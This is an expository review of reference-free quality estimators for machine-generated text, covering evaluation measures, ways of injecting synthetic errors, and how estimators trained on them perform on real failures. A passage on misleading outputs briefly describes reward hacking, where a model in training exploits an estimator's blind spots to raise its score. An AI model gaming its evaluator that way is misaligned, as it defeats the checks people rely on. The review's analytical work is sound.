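# Reference-free quality estimators trained on synthetic errors, and whether they detect real failures in language model outputs

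## What a reference-free quality estimator is and what it has to catch

A reference-free quality estimator is a model that gives machine-written text a score or a yes/no flag without a correct answer to compare it with. In most designs, it also takes the source the text should be faithful to, such as the document behind a summary, the sentence behind a translation, or the transcript behind a clinical note. Researchers in machine translation have long called this task quality estimation, and Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2017), in *Referenceless Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, applied it to sentences that dialogue systems generate from structured data. Labelled failures are scarce, so developers often train estimators on good text to which they have deliberately added errors.

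### Scoring with a reference and without one

Suppose a council publishes this notice:

> Calder Street library will close on 3 June for roof repairs. The council expects the work to take six weeks and cost £240,000. Loans due during the closure will renew automatically.

A system summarises a library notice as "The library will close on 3 June for six months of roof repairs." The summary gets one fact wrong, because the closure will last about six weeks. The notice is the source, the input to which the output must be faithful. A reference is a correct or human-written answer to the same task, such as a librarian's own summary: "Calder Street library shuts for about six weeks from 3 June."

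A reference-based measure compares the system's summary with the librarian's, so it can catch the mismatch between "six months" and "six weeks". But it can't check details she left out, such as the cost, if the system had put it at £420,000. A reference-free estimator scores the summary using the notice itself. In the notation of *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026), it computes a score q = f(x, ŷ) from the source x and the output ŷ, and a filter keeps the output if q reaches a threshold γ. That paper sets a separate γ for each translation direction.

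References are often missing because they cost money. Dušek and colleagues noted that most measures based on word overlap need at least four human references per item to be reliable. Everyday requests come without references, since a person who already had a correct summary of a new document would not ask for one. Organised evaluations also lack some references. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2 of the 16 language pairs in the yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had none. The organisers of the translation task deliberately produced no references for English–Italian, and the translators for English–Maasai had not finished in time. For 2026, the WMT (2026) overview of evaluation tasks announces references made by correcting machine translations or by synthetic generation.

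A reference can also be wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Some of these discrepancies may reflect a strict standard, because a concise note can properly leave things out, but the notes are still poor references.

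How much accuracy an evaluator loses without a reference is less clear. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's MetricX-25 model with and without one. Averaged over nine language pairs, the model agreed with human raters on 54.9% of comparisons between translations when it had a reference and 54.1% when it didn't. Lavie and colleagues found a larger gap among competing systems. chrF, a simple count of character sequences shared with the reference, scored 0.554 on their accuracy measure for single passages, while the best reference-free entry scored 0.533. They call the strength of such simple measures surprising and do not claim to have explained it.

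### Three designs that are easy to confuse

"Reference-free" says only what an evaluator lacks. What it does have varies, and so does how it came to do the job.

A **trained estimator that receives the source** has learned from many scored or labeled examples to map a source and an output to a number. For the library notice, it has the information it needs to catch "six months", because its input includes "six weeks" from the source.

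A **trained estimator that receives only the prompt and the output** cannot check the output against a source document. If the prompt is "When does the library reopen?" and the library's notice isn't attached, the estimator can react only to clumsy wording, self-contradiction or conflicts with facts it learned in training. It could miss a false claim that the roof repair will take six months, because that is a believable length. Such an estimator may still agree fairly well with human ratings. The WMT organisers included Sentinel-cand, a model that receives only the translation, to find out whether a metric could score well on their tests without the source. It ranked low overall, as they had hoped. But on the two language pairs without references, its average agreement with human ratings was 0.542, above the 0.501 of COMETKiwi, a widely used estimator that does receive the source, and close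 to the 0.554 of the reference-free version of MetricX-25. Weak translation systems tend to write awkwardly, and that may be enough to rank them. Agreement with human ratings therefore does not establish that an estimator compares the output with its source.

A **prompted LLM judge** is a general language model asked to assess an output, with or without the source in the prompt. It may have had no training on injected errors. Its strengths differ from those of a trained estimator, even on the same data. On the 14 pairs with references in Lavie and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 as a judge scored higher than the reference-free MetricX-25 at ranking whole translation systems (0.849 against 0.681) but lower at scoring single passages (0.489 against 0.524). Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026), in *CompactQE*, found much the same pattern with small open models as judges. Qwen3 reached 0.83 on whole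 systems against 0.71 for MetricX-25, while the open judges fell clearly behind trained estimators on single passages.

A finding about one design therefore may not hold for another. What counts as an error can also depend on the evaluator's inputs. If a summary of the notice correctly adds that the library opened in 1962, an evaluator that checks only against the notice will still count the addition as unsupported. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) attributes a disagreement in the literature to this difference in inputs. Earlier studies that checked only against the source rated language models' summaries as more factually consistent than human ones. When the paper's evaluators checked each claim against outside knowledge sources, human summaries scored higher by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13.

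### Injected errors, natural errors and misleading outputs

An injected error (also called a synthetic error) is one put into a text on purpose, by rule, with a model or by hand, so that its presence is known. For example, changing "weeks" to "months" in the accurate summary "The library will close on 3 June for six weeks of roof repairs" produces a flawed text that nobody has to label afterwards. Injected errors are used in tests as well as in training data. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of summaries of novels, used three language models to rewrite human-written summaries with eight kinds of hallucination, based on the names, organisations and numbers in the originals.

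A natural error is one that a system or writer makes in ordinary use and that somebody later finds and labels. For example, a summariser might write "All library loans will renew for six weeks" when the notice gives six weeks as the length of the repairs and says that only some loans will renew. Changing one word would not correct the sentence. *Thomson* (2026) assesses language models with two older tests that contain natural errors, CoGenSumm and XSumFaith. In both, the task is to judge whether a sentence written by a summarisation system is faithful to its news article.

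A misleading output is a flawed output that somebody selected, trained a model to produce, or wrote, so that it looks correct. Imagine that the council samples a hundred summaries, keeps the one with the highest estimator score, and gets this:

> Calder Street library will close on 3 June for roof repairs. The council expects the work to take six weeks and to cost £240,000. Loans will renew automatically.

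It repeats the notice almost word for word but drops six words, "that fall due during the closure". A borrower whose book is due on 1 June will think she has nothing to do. The mistake about loans resembles the natural one above, but the selection favoured a version that makes it hard to spot. Training can also favour outputs whose mistakes are hard to spot. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects bad translations that MetricX fails to penalise and links such gaps to reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to raise its score without getting better at the task.

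The three names refer to where an error came from, and the same wrong words can have different origins. For example, a careless summariser could write "six months" without anyone planting the error. "Synthetic" can also be ambiguous, because it sometimes describes the labels rather than the errors. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes training on synthetic annotations of actual translation errors, which means that a translation system made the errors and a strong judge model labelled them. Those are natural errors with machine-made labels. MetricX-25 was trained mostly on human ratings of real translations, plus a small share of artificial bad ones, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well an estimator can learn from injected errors alone.

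### The measures

One hypothetical test can illustrate most of the measures. An estimator checks 100 summaries, 10 flawed and 90 sound. It flags 17 of them, 8 flawed and 9 sound.

| Measure | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | Share of flawed outputs that the estimator flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of sound outputs that it flags | 9 of 90, or 10% |
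| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are in fact flawed | 8 of 17, or 47% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the detection rate and the share of sound outputs that pass | (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85% |
| AUC | Chance that a random flawed output scores below a random sound one, with ties as half | Right order in 810 of the 900 possible pairs: 0.90 |
| Paired discrimination | How often a flawed text scores below its own sound version, with ties as half | Of 20 pairs, 12 in the right order, 4 ties, 4 reversed: 0.70 |
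| Pearson correlation | How closely scores follow human ratings along a straight line, from −1 to 1 | Ratings 1, 2, 3 against scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.4: 0.5 |

Balanced accuracy is useful because plain accuracy can be high even for an estimator that never flags anything. Such an estimator would judge 90 of these 100 summaries correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance. Unlike the detection and false-alarm rates, precision also depends on how common errors are, and it falls as they become rarer.

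AUC stands for the area under a curve, the one that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It separates two things that a detection rate on its own runs together: how well the scores tell flawed from sound, and where somebody drew the line. Fox and colleagues give a clean example from physician-labelled clinical texts. They ran two versions of a judge's prompt, one of which also asked whether the text was complete. With that addition detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, which looks like progress until one sees that false alarms rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. The AUCs of the two versions were 0.800 and 0.811, and at a false-alarm rate of 10% both detected the same share of errors. The longer prompt had made the judge readier to flag and hardly any better at telling the texts apart. (These texts came without source documents, and Fox and colleagues caution that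 judging them is a different task from checking a note against its transcript.)

Paired discrimination is the easiest of these measures to do well on, because the two texts differ only in the error. In use, nobody has the error-free version to compare with, so Fox and colleagues treat the measure as an upper bound on what a judge could do. Pearson correlation does not involve a threshold, and multiplying every score by ten does not change it, so a developer who knows only the correlation does not know which outputs to hold back.

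### Current uses, and the question they raise

Estimators are used most routinely in translation. Guttmann and colleagues call quality estimation a critical part of professional translation because it indicates how far to trust a text that has no reference. In a new WMT (2026) task, systems must pick out translations that a publisher could release without human correction. The organisers forbid references to match real use, and they list filtering training data and automatic post-editing as further applications. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies LLM judges and a trained estimator to translated benchmarks, where a bad translation can lower a model's measured accuracy. Outside translation, factual consistency checks cover summaries and, increasingly, clinical notes that software drafts from recorded consultations.

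Developers also use estimators to choose among outputs, which can pass the estimators' faults on to other models. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google sampled 128 translations of each selected source text from Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a reference-free version of MetricX to keep the best. Google then used the same estimator for part of the reward when it trained its translation models further. An error that the estimator overlooks can therefore enter a model through both the data and the reward. Choosing outputs this way may also bias evaluation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use quality estimation to re-rank their own outputs.

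All of these uses depend on how well an estimator detects errors that nobody planted. An estimator trained on swapped numbers and dates could catch "six months" just by checking whether the phrase appears in the notice. That check would miss "Loans will renew automatically", because every remaining word appears in the notice. The difference between an estimator's performance on injected and natural errors is its transfer gap, which only a test on natural errors can measure. Does success on injected errors predict success on natural errors, and on outputs that somebody selected or wrote to mislead, or that come from a model trained to mislead?

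## How errors are injected into good text

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealised setting, an estimator trained only on good text typically cannot detect hallucinations, and that adding statements labelled as false makes detection possible.

### Why correct examples are not enough

Their setting builds on E. Mark Gold's work in the 1960s on how a learner could work out a language from examples. It starts with a list of candidate sets of statements, L₁, L₂ and so on, each representing one way the world might be. One of these sets, K, contains exactly the true statements, but the detector isn't told which one it is. The language model under test is represented by the set G of all its possible outputs, and it hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

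At each step, the detector receives a member of K. An adversary chooses the order and may repeat items, but must eventually show every member of K. The detector can also check whether finitely many statements belong to G or to the candidate sets. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if, after some step, all its guesses are right.

Karbasi and colleagues showed that a detector can do this exactly when a learner could identify K itself from the same examples. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections of sets allow that, and few do. The trouble comes from candidates that are too large. Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers, and the model under test outputs every whole number. It hallucinates if K is any of the finite sets, and doesn't if K is the infinite one. The adversary can list new numbers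 until the detector clears the model, then repeat old ones until the detector flags it, then go back to new ones, for ever. (The paper's own example of a hopeless collection, the multiples of each whole number, looks like a slip. The greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far eventually gives K away. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

Labelled falsehoods make detection possible for every such list of candidates. Suppose the adversary has to go through every possible statement and mark it true or false. The proof is then short. The detector checks whether each statement marked false is in G, the set of statements the model can output, and flags the model if it finds one there. If the model can output a falsehood, the detector reaches it after finitely many steps.

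For a developer, this is a reason to want flawed examples, but little more. The theorem concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas an estimator has to score one output at a time. The setting has no prompts and no corrupted data. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples reliable detection needs, and whether detection still works when some are mislabelled. The positive result also requires every false statement to appear eventually, because the detector in the proof only looks statements up and does not generalise. An injection method doesn't meet that requirement, because it produces only some kinds of falsehood.

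Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried crowdsourcing labels for real failures, but the workers' agreement was too low to rely on. They cite an earlier study in which the agreement coefficient reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example. They then labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves, which was enough for development and testing but not for training, so they injected errors to create the training data.

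### Editing words by rule

The crudest methods change words without regard to what they mean. Dušek and colleagues used five rules to corrupt sentences about restaurants and hotels:

- remove a word;
- duplicate a word where it stands;
- duplicate a word at a random position;
- add a random word;
- replace a word with a random one.

The random words came from a dictionary built from the training outputs. One human reference in the data reads "la ciccia is a moderate price restaurant in bernal heights". Removing a word could give "la ciccia is a price restaurant in bernal heights", and duplicating one could give "la ciccia is a moderate price price restaurant in bernal heights".

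The rules imitate some of the faults that Dušek and colleagues had seen in dialogue systems. They set the exact number of edits, which determines the training label. They also take almost no effort to apply. The researchers added human references and corrupted copies of both the references and the rated outputs, which expanded the training set from 1,476 examples to 45,137. The rules hardly ever produce a fluent sentence with a wrong fact in it, because few random words both fit the grammar and contradict the source.

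Kryściński and colleagues wanted errors that leave the sentence readable. Their estimator, FactCC, checks one sentence of a summary against the whole news article. To make a training example, they sampled a sentence from the article itself, so that it was faithful to the article by construction, and then applied a rule to it. These fragments come from their examples:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
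| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Noise | Snow was predicted | Snow was was predicted |

The first two rules use a program that recognises names and numbers to pick a replacement from the same article. The program sorts them into only two groups, one for people, places and institutions and one for dates and other numbers. Because the first group mixes different kinds of names, one swap made Bordeaux the coach of Charlton. The negation rule picks an auxiliary verb and adds "not" to it, or removes the "not" if there is one.

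Unlike the other four changes, noise appears in all of Kryściński and colleagues' training examples, both sound and flawed, because they expected real summaries to contain such glitches. A doubled word in their data therefore carries no information about the label, whereas Dušek and colleagues treated a doubled word as an error.

If every correct example were a sentence copied from the article, an estimator could do well by treating any new wording as a mistake. Kryściński and colleagues therefore also translated sentences into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English, and labelled the resulting paraphrases as correct. They then applied the error rules to both the paraphrases and the originals.

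These rules control the type of error and its exact position. A version of FactCC used the positions to learn to highlight the faulty words. The method requires a translation service and a name recogniser, after which generating more examples takes little extra work. The choice of errors had some empirical basis, because Kryściński and colleagues had read the outputs of real summarisers and found that wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common mistakes.

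The FactCC rules build each example from a single sentence, so they cannot produce a mistake that comes from merging several. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) quotes a real mistake of this kind. A summariser placed two boys from Delaware in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there. The summary states the wrong relation between correct names. Goyal and Durrett found that when the FactCC rules did misrepresent an event using material from the article, the cause was almost always a pronoun swap. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports a related weakness in FactCC, which cannot correctly classify highly abstractive summaries, those that recast an article in new words. Adding rules has limited benefit because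 it is hard to simulate every type of inconsistency, as *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) points out.

Rule-based swaps are still in use. *PlainQAFact* (2025) tests evaluators on plain-language summaries of medical research after a program has swapped terms for others from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. A second version of the test uses edits by GPT-4o.

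### Letting a generator make the mistake

An estimator trained on errors produced by a rule may learn to recognize little beyond that rule's output. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, trained a model on sentences corrupted by randomly swapping words of the same part of speech. Its accuracy was 98.5% on further sentences of that kind, but fell to 29.6% on sentences in which synonyms had replaced some words without introducing errors. The model marked about 70% of this correct text as wrong, apparently because the words were new.

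Goyal and Durrett instead collected mistakes that a generator makes on its own. A paraphrasing model typically searches for several good answers at once and keeps a ranked shortlist, called the beam. They had such a model write ten paraphrases of each sentence and kept the lowest-ranked ones, assuming that these contain more factual errors than the top-ranked one.

In an invented example, the original is "The council expects the work to take six weeks", and a low-ranked paraphrase is "The council expects to work for six weeks". No name or number has changed, but in the paraphrase the council does the work itself. None of the FactCC rules would produce this error.

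Since nobody chose the error, the label has to be derived by comparing texts. Goyal and Durrett used a parser to break each low-ranked paraphrase into grammatical relations between pairs of words, such as a verb and its subject. They labelled a relation as supported if it also occurs in the original sentence or in a trusted paraphrase of it. If it occurs in neither but does occur in the top-ranked paraphrase, they left it unlabelled because it might be a sound rewording. They labelled all other relations as unsupported, which in the example would include the one between "council" and "work".

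The 20,000 sentence pairs yielded 100,000 training examples with about 520,000 labelled relations, roughly 30% of them unsupported. A model trained on these examples scored 88.4% on held-out data of the same kind, 82.9% on the synonym sentences and 90.2% on the word swaps. The model trained on word swaps scored 71.6% on the paraphrases. All of these tests used automatically labelled data, but they show that the word swaps covered a much narrower range of cases.

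With this method, a developer can choose how far down the beam to look, but not what kind of mistake to introduce. The method also requires a paraphrase collection, a paraphrasing model and a parser. Each example again covers one sentence. The method cannot label omissions, because its labels attach to relations in the output, and an omitted fact has no relation there.

Goyal and Durrett added a method that creates unsupported additions by editing the source instead of the output. For example, the output might be "The council expects the work to take six weeks and cost £240,000". If the source is a copy of that sentence with "and cost £240,000" deleted, the output contains an unsupported cost but still reads naturally. Goyal and Durrett delete a random run of words, so the shortened source may read less naturally than the output. With this data and a set of unrelated but similar-looking sentences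 in the training mix, accuracy on such additions rose from 73.9% to 97.6%.

Masking gives back some control over where the error goes, because the developer chooses which part of a good text to blank out before a language model fills the gap. *CLIFF* (2021) uses masking to make bad summaries, which serve to teach a summariser what to avoid. One of its reference summaries says that a short-eared owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" is now recuperating well. When the place was masked, the model wrote "found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire", and when the condition was masked too, it wrote "found dead in London". An entity swap on the same sentence instead replaced Flintshire with Bettisfield, another place mentioned in the article.

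The refilled text fits the grammar around it, and the false detail can be absent from the source. Each gap takes one run of a language model. The developer chooses the gap's position and length but not what fills it. SEScore, a metric trained on synthetic errors, also estimates how serious each error is. The text outside the gap stays the same, which can be a weakness because the refill may contradict it. The complete sentence about the owl now says that a bird found dead is recuperating well, and an estimator could flag that contradiction without looking at the source.

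### Asking a language model for a named error

Current language models can follow an instruction such as "change the year of a citation", so developers can choose the type of error as well as its place. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *HalluPeer* to put errors into peer reviews of machine learning papers. They count a claim in a review as hallucinated if the submitted paper contradicts it or doesn't support it, so harsh opinions don't count as errors.

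Lin and colleagues first built a catalogue of errors, starting from nine broad categories that include wrong numbers, wrong entities, exaggeration and faulty reasoning. Three language models separately split each category into narrower ones, and the researchers kept a narrower category only if at least two of the models had proposed something similar. To remove duplicates, they had models compare about 86,800 pairs of categories, which left 434 pairs for human experts to judge. The finished catalogue is a tree with 265 nodes, 205 of them end points specific enough to serve as instructions. One branch runs from "Number" through "Year Discrepancy" to "Citation Year Substitution".

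The source text was 38,063 reviews of 12,000 papers from two large conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. A language model compared each review with the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer sums up the case for the decision. Lin and colleagues injected errors only into reviews whose main points the meta-review had clearly adopted.

Next, the pipeline matches error types to sentences. A model tags each sentence with its topic, such as novelty or evaluation, and rules out error categories that cannot apply. A number error needs an explicit figure in the sentence, so "several datasets" doesn't qualify. The pipeline also checks whether the specific error would leave a believable review sentence. This produces more than 10.1 million pairs of sentences and error types, or nearly ten per sentence.

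For each pairing that passes, a model receives the sentence and the instruction and rewrites the sentence, changing as little else as possible. Suppose a review contains this sentence:

> The method beats the baseline on three of the five datasets.

An instruction to overgeneralise the result could turn it into this:

> The method beats the baseline on every dataset.

(The sentences are made up for illustration.)

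In the last step, a model compares the original sentence with the edited one, and the pipeline discards the edit if the model judges that both mean the same thing. The prompt defines a change of meaning as any difference in facts, emphasis, scope or certainty.

This method requires several model calls per example and expert time for the catalogue, but no human labelling of individual errors. The developer controls the type of error, its place and how many errors a review contains. But an estimator may learn to recognise the editing model's style. Lin and colleagues tested for this by having two other models, from Mistral and Meta, inject the errors in the test set. Their main detector's F1, which combines precision and detection rate, fell by at most two points, and with the Meta model it didn't fall at all. So the detector wasn't relying on one model's wording. However, all three models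 used the same catalogue and procedure, so the test cannot show how well the detector finds other kinds of errors.

A more serious limitation is that every edit stays inside one sentence. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that real hallucinations may involve more complex failures of reasoning, which local editing cannot easily imitate. In one example from their collection of errors in real reviews, a paper on modelling opponents in games described a strategy as "akin to the maximax strategy". The reviewer misread this as "minimax" and complained that it seemed to contradict a nearby sentence that really was about minimax. An injector could substitute the one word, but producing the complaint would also require adding the false inference that followed from it. In a long argument, every later step might need to change.

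OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code by hand to train its CriticGPT model. Developers of synthetic translation data have looked for cheaper ways to produce realistic mistakes.

### When the label is wrong

All these methods produce labels automatically, and each can label a text wrongly.

The most common concern is that an edit may not introduce an error. Dušek and colleagues reduced this risk by changing articles and punctuation only when there were no other words to change. Entity swaps can leave a sentence correct because two names can refer to the same thing. Masking can too. If a model filled the gap in the owl sentence with "north Wales", the sentence would still give a correct location, since Flintshire is in north Wales. For low-ranked paraphrases, Goyal and Durrett labelled 100 of their sentence pairs by hand and found that the automatic labels agreed with theirs 82%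 of the time. Some disagreements arose because the method marked valid synonyms as unsupported, and others because it marked a relation as supported when the relation occurred in the source but in a different context. In a borderline example from their 2021 paper, the source describes a gold pendant, and the method labels "necklace" in the low-ranked paraphrase as an error.

The final check in HalluPeer removes only some harmless edits, because it compares the new sentence with the old one and not with the paper. If an edit changes "the method may help" to "the method helps", it passes the check because the two sentences differ in certainty. The new sentence then counts as a hallucination, even if the paper proves that the method helps.

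Other wrong labels come from "clean" text that already contained errors. XSum, a widely used collection of BBC articles, treats the first sentence of each article as its summary. Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier finding that 75% of these summaries are noisy or not factual with respect to the rest of the article. A developer who labels them all as clean is teaching the estimator to accept unsupported facts. The clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues audited would be no better. Peer reviews seem much cleaner. Two experts read 1,161 real ones for Lin and colleagues and found hallucinations in 20, or 1.7%. But the filter in HalluPeer tests whether a review influenced the decision, not whether it was accurate. An edit can also correct a sentence that was originally wrong, which reverses the labels. In the example above, if the method had really beaten the baseline on all five datasets,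 the reviewer's "three of the five" would be the mistake and the injected "every dataset" would be true.

FactCC largely avoids this problem by sampling its sentences from the source. Comparison labels also help. If the estimator is trained only to rank the corrupted copy below the original, a mistake already in the original does less damage, as long as the edit doesn't repair it.

Several edits to one text can interfere with each other. In the restaurant sentence, duplicating "price" and then removing one of the copies restores the original, but the label records two errors. FactCC's negation rule would also undo itself if applied twice to the same verb. Edits can also overlap. If "six weeks" becomes "six months" and then "six years", the label counts two errors where a reader would find one. This may not be rare in short texts. If each edit replaces one of ten words at random, two edits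 hit the same word 10% of the time, and at least two of three edits do so 28% of the time. The label then overstates the damage, and the problem grows with the number of edits.

Deletions have a difficulty of their own, because the fact may survive somewhere else. Consider this summary of the library notice:

> The library closes on 3 June for six weeks of roof repairs and reopens in mid-July.

Deleting "six weeks of" doesn't remove the fact, because a reader can still work out the length of the closure from the two dates. Repetition can cause the same problem when a developer cuts the source instead. If a long document gives the cost of the repairs twice and the developer deletes only one mention, the output is still faithful but is labeled unfaithful. Goyal and Durrett ran little risk of this, since their sources were single sentences. A consultation transcript or a clinical note may repeat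 the same symptom several times, so anyone who builds a benchmark by removing facts from notes has to find every mention.

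## How an estimator learns from ratings and from error counts

A damaged text needs a label before it can be used for training. A developer can give it a lowered version of the undamaged text's rating, or can record only that one copy is worse than another. Dušek and colleagues lowered ratings in their 2017 estimator and added ranked pairs in 2019. Both models are small recurrent networks and now mostly of historical interest, but later estimators still use both kinds of label.

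### Taking points off a human rating

The 2017 estimator predicts a rating for a dialogue system's sentence from the sentence and the structured data behind it. The data might give a restaurant's name, its area and a moderate price range, and the system might write "la ciccia, is in the bernal heights area with a moderate price range". The estimator has two encoders, one for the data and one for the sentence. Each is a network that processes a sequence item by item and condenses it into a list of numbers. Further layers combine the two lists into a single number, the predicted rating.

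Crowd workers had rated 2,460 outputs of three dialogue systems on a scale from 1 to 6, with at least three ratings per output. Dušek and colleagues trained on the median. The training loss is the squared error, so predicting 3 for an output with a median of 5 gives a loss of 4. Before training, a program replaces most names and other values with placeholders wherever they match the data. A wrong value stays in the text, so this step exposes some factual errors before the network processes the text.

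The label for an output with injected errors is its human rating minus one point per error, except that the first error lowers a rating of 5.5 or 6 to 4. An output that people rated 5 gets a label of 4 with one error and 3 with two. The researchers assumed a rating of 6 for the human references they added, because nobody had rated these. The rule is coarse because sentences rated 5, 5.5 and 6 all get a 4 after one error, and a doubled word lowers the label as much as a random word that changes the meaning.

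The network was trained on the human-rated and synthetic examples together for 20 passes, then on the human-rated examples alone for up to 500 passes, so the human ratings determined the final scale of its scores.

### Adding pairs with a ranking but no rating

Dušek, Sevegnani and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, extended the network so that it could score two outputs at once. They added a second copy of the output encoder and the layers above it, with the same weights as the first. They then made training pairs by damaging the same text to different degrees, as in this example from the paper:

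| Injected errors | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 | house of nanking serves chinese food. |
| 1 | house of nanking restaurant chinese food. |
| 2 | house of nanking serves food chinese food cheaply. |

In error-count ranking, the estimator learns to give the higher score to whichever of two versions of a text has fewer errors. Each text can have up to four errors and yields nine pairs. Four pairs contain the original and a version with one, two, three or four errors. The other five contain two damaged versions, such as one with a single error and one with three.

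A single loss covers both kinds of example:

L = (1 − I)(ŷ − y)² + I·max(0, 1 − (ŷ − ŷ′))

- I is 1 if the training example is a ranked pair and 0 if it is a single rated output.
- y is the rating that the label gives. A ranked pair doesn't have one.
- ŷ is the score that the estimator predicts. In a ranked pair, it is the score of the better version, the one with fewer errors.
- ŷ′ is the predicted score of the worse version. A single rated output doesn't have one.
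- max(0, …) replaces a negative value with zero.

For a rated output, the loss reduces to the squared error. For a ranked pair, the loss penalizes the estimator unless it scores the better version at least one point higher than the other.

Suppose the estimator gives 4.2 to a text with one error and 3.6 to a version of the same text with two. The lead is 0.6, so the loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the estimator adds 2 to both scores, they become 6.2 and 5.6, and the lead and the loss don't change.

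Suppose a developer holds back every output that scores below 4. The developer would hold back the text with two errors under the original scores, but release both texts under the shifted scores. The ranking loss is the same for both sets of scores, so training on ranked pairs alone favors neither set and can't establish a pass mark.

Both members of a synthetic pair come from the same text, so the ranking loss never compares scores across different texts. The estimator could add 2 to the score of every version of a sentence about a hotel and nothing to any version of a sentence about a restaurant, and the loss would stay the same. A badly damaged hotel sentence could then outscore a sound restaurant sentence. The estimator's shared weights make such arbitrary shifts less likely, but the loss doesn't rule them out.

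Rated examples supply the missing reference point for the scores. If the label for the first text is 4, the squared error is 0.04 for a prediction of 4.2 and 4.84 for a prediction of 6.2. A developer still has to decide which score is good enough, and that depends on how common real errors are.

### Results on outputs that people had judged

Both studies tested their estimators on human-rated outputs of real dialogue systems. Injected errors appeared only in the training data. The 2019 study reports these results on the same 2,460 rated outputs as before:

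| Training data | Pearson correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 0.253 | 0.917 |
| Plus damaged system outputs with lowered ratings | 0.332 | 0.924 |
| Plus ranked pairs made from those outputs | 0.347 | 0.936 |
| Human ratings plus damaged outputs and references with lowered ratings | 0.343 | 0.922 |
| Plus ranked pairs made from those outputs and references | 0.369 | 0.925 |

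The scores' correlation with human ratings rose from 0.253 to 0.369, and most of the gain came from lowered ratings. Ranked pairs added 0.015 in one setting and 0.026 in the other. A correlation of 0.369 is still modest, since the scores then account for about 14% of the variation in human ratings.

Mean absolute error, the average distance between a predicted and a human rating, got slightly worse, as did a related measure that gives large errors more weight. On that second measure, the final model scored 1.250, worse than the 1.233 it would have scored by giving every output the average rating of 4.5. The estimator had become better at ordering outputs but not at rating them. Dušek and colleagues suggest that the ranked pairs caused this because they carry no exact rating. The pairs can't fully explain it, since the error had already risen a little with lowered ratings alone. In 2017, lowered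 ratings had reduced mean absolute error from 0.948 to 0.914, while correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.330.

The 2017 gain has an ambiguity of its own. Damaging rated outputs brought the correlation only to 0.283, and the larger jump came when the researchers added human references, both sound and damaged. Those references were also extra examples of good writing about restaurants and hotels, so the injected errors may not deserve all the credit. The 2019 results are clearer. There, damaged copies of the rated outputs, with no new sound text, raised the correlation from 0.253 to 0.332. (The researchers had found a bug in the 2017 code that left some of the outputs unused.)

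The 2019 model was also tested on relative judgements, in which people had ranked the outputs of 21 systems for the same data. The model learned from human rankings and synthetic pairs, without any ratings. Its accuracy at picking the better of two outputs rose from 0.708 with human rankings alone to 0.732 with pairs made from system outputs. Adding pairs made from references raised it to 0.740 but required more than eight times as much training data.

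These results are evidence that training on injected errors can help with natural ones when it supplements training on human judgements. Every model was trained on human judgements too, and for most, these included judgements of the same systems. Neither study trained an estimator on injected errors alone or measured how well its estimator recognised new injected errors, so the transfer gap is unknown.

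In the 2017 study by Dušek and colleagues, injected errors helped the estimator with a dialogue system absent from its human ratings, but not with an absent domain. When they trained only on restaurant data and tested on hotels, the correlation was 0.162 both without injected errors and with the large synthetic set. Training on just 100 rated hotel outputs plus synthetic data gave 0.264. When they left out one dialogue system, LOLS, and tested on its outputs, synthetic data raised the correlation from 0.097 to 0.247, but training on 100 rated LOLS outputs without synthetic data gave 0.341.

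### Whether more errors make a worse text

Error-count ranking assumes that a text with two errors is worse than a text with one. The Nanking example makes this doubtful. A separate set of edits produced each version. The version with two errors repeats "food" and adds "cheaply", but it keeps the verb that the version with one error has lost, so a reader might well find it easier to understand.

The assumption can also fail in more serious ways. Suppose the correct instruction on a medicine is:

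> Take 1 tablet every 8 hours.

Here are two damaged copies:

> Take 8 tablets every hour.

> Tkae 1 tablte every 8 huors.

The first copy contains one error, a reversed dosage that could poison someone. The second has three typos, but almost any reader would still take the right dose. Training an estimator to rank copies by error count teaches it to prefer the first, because it has fewer errors.

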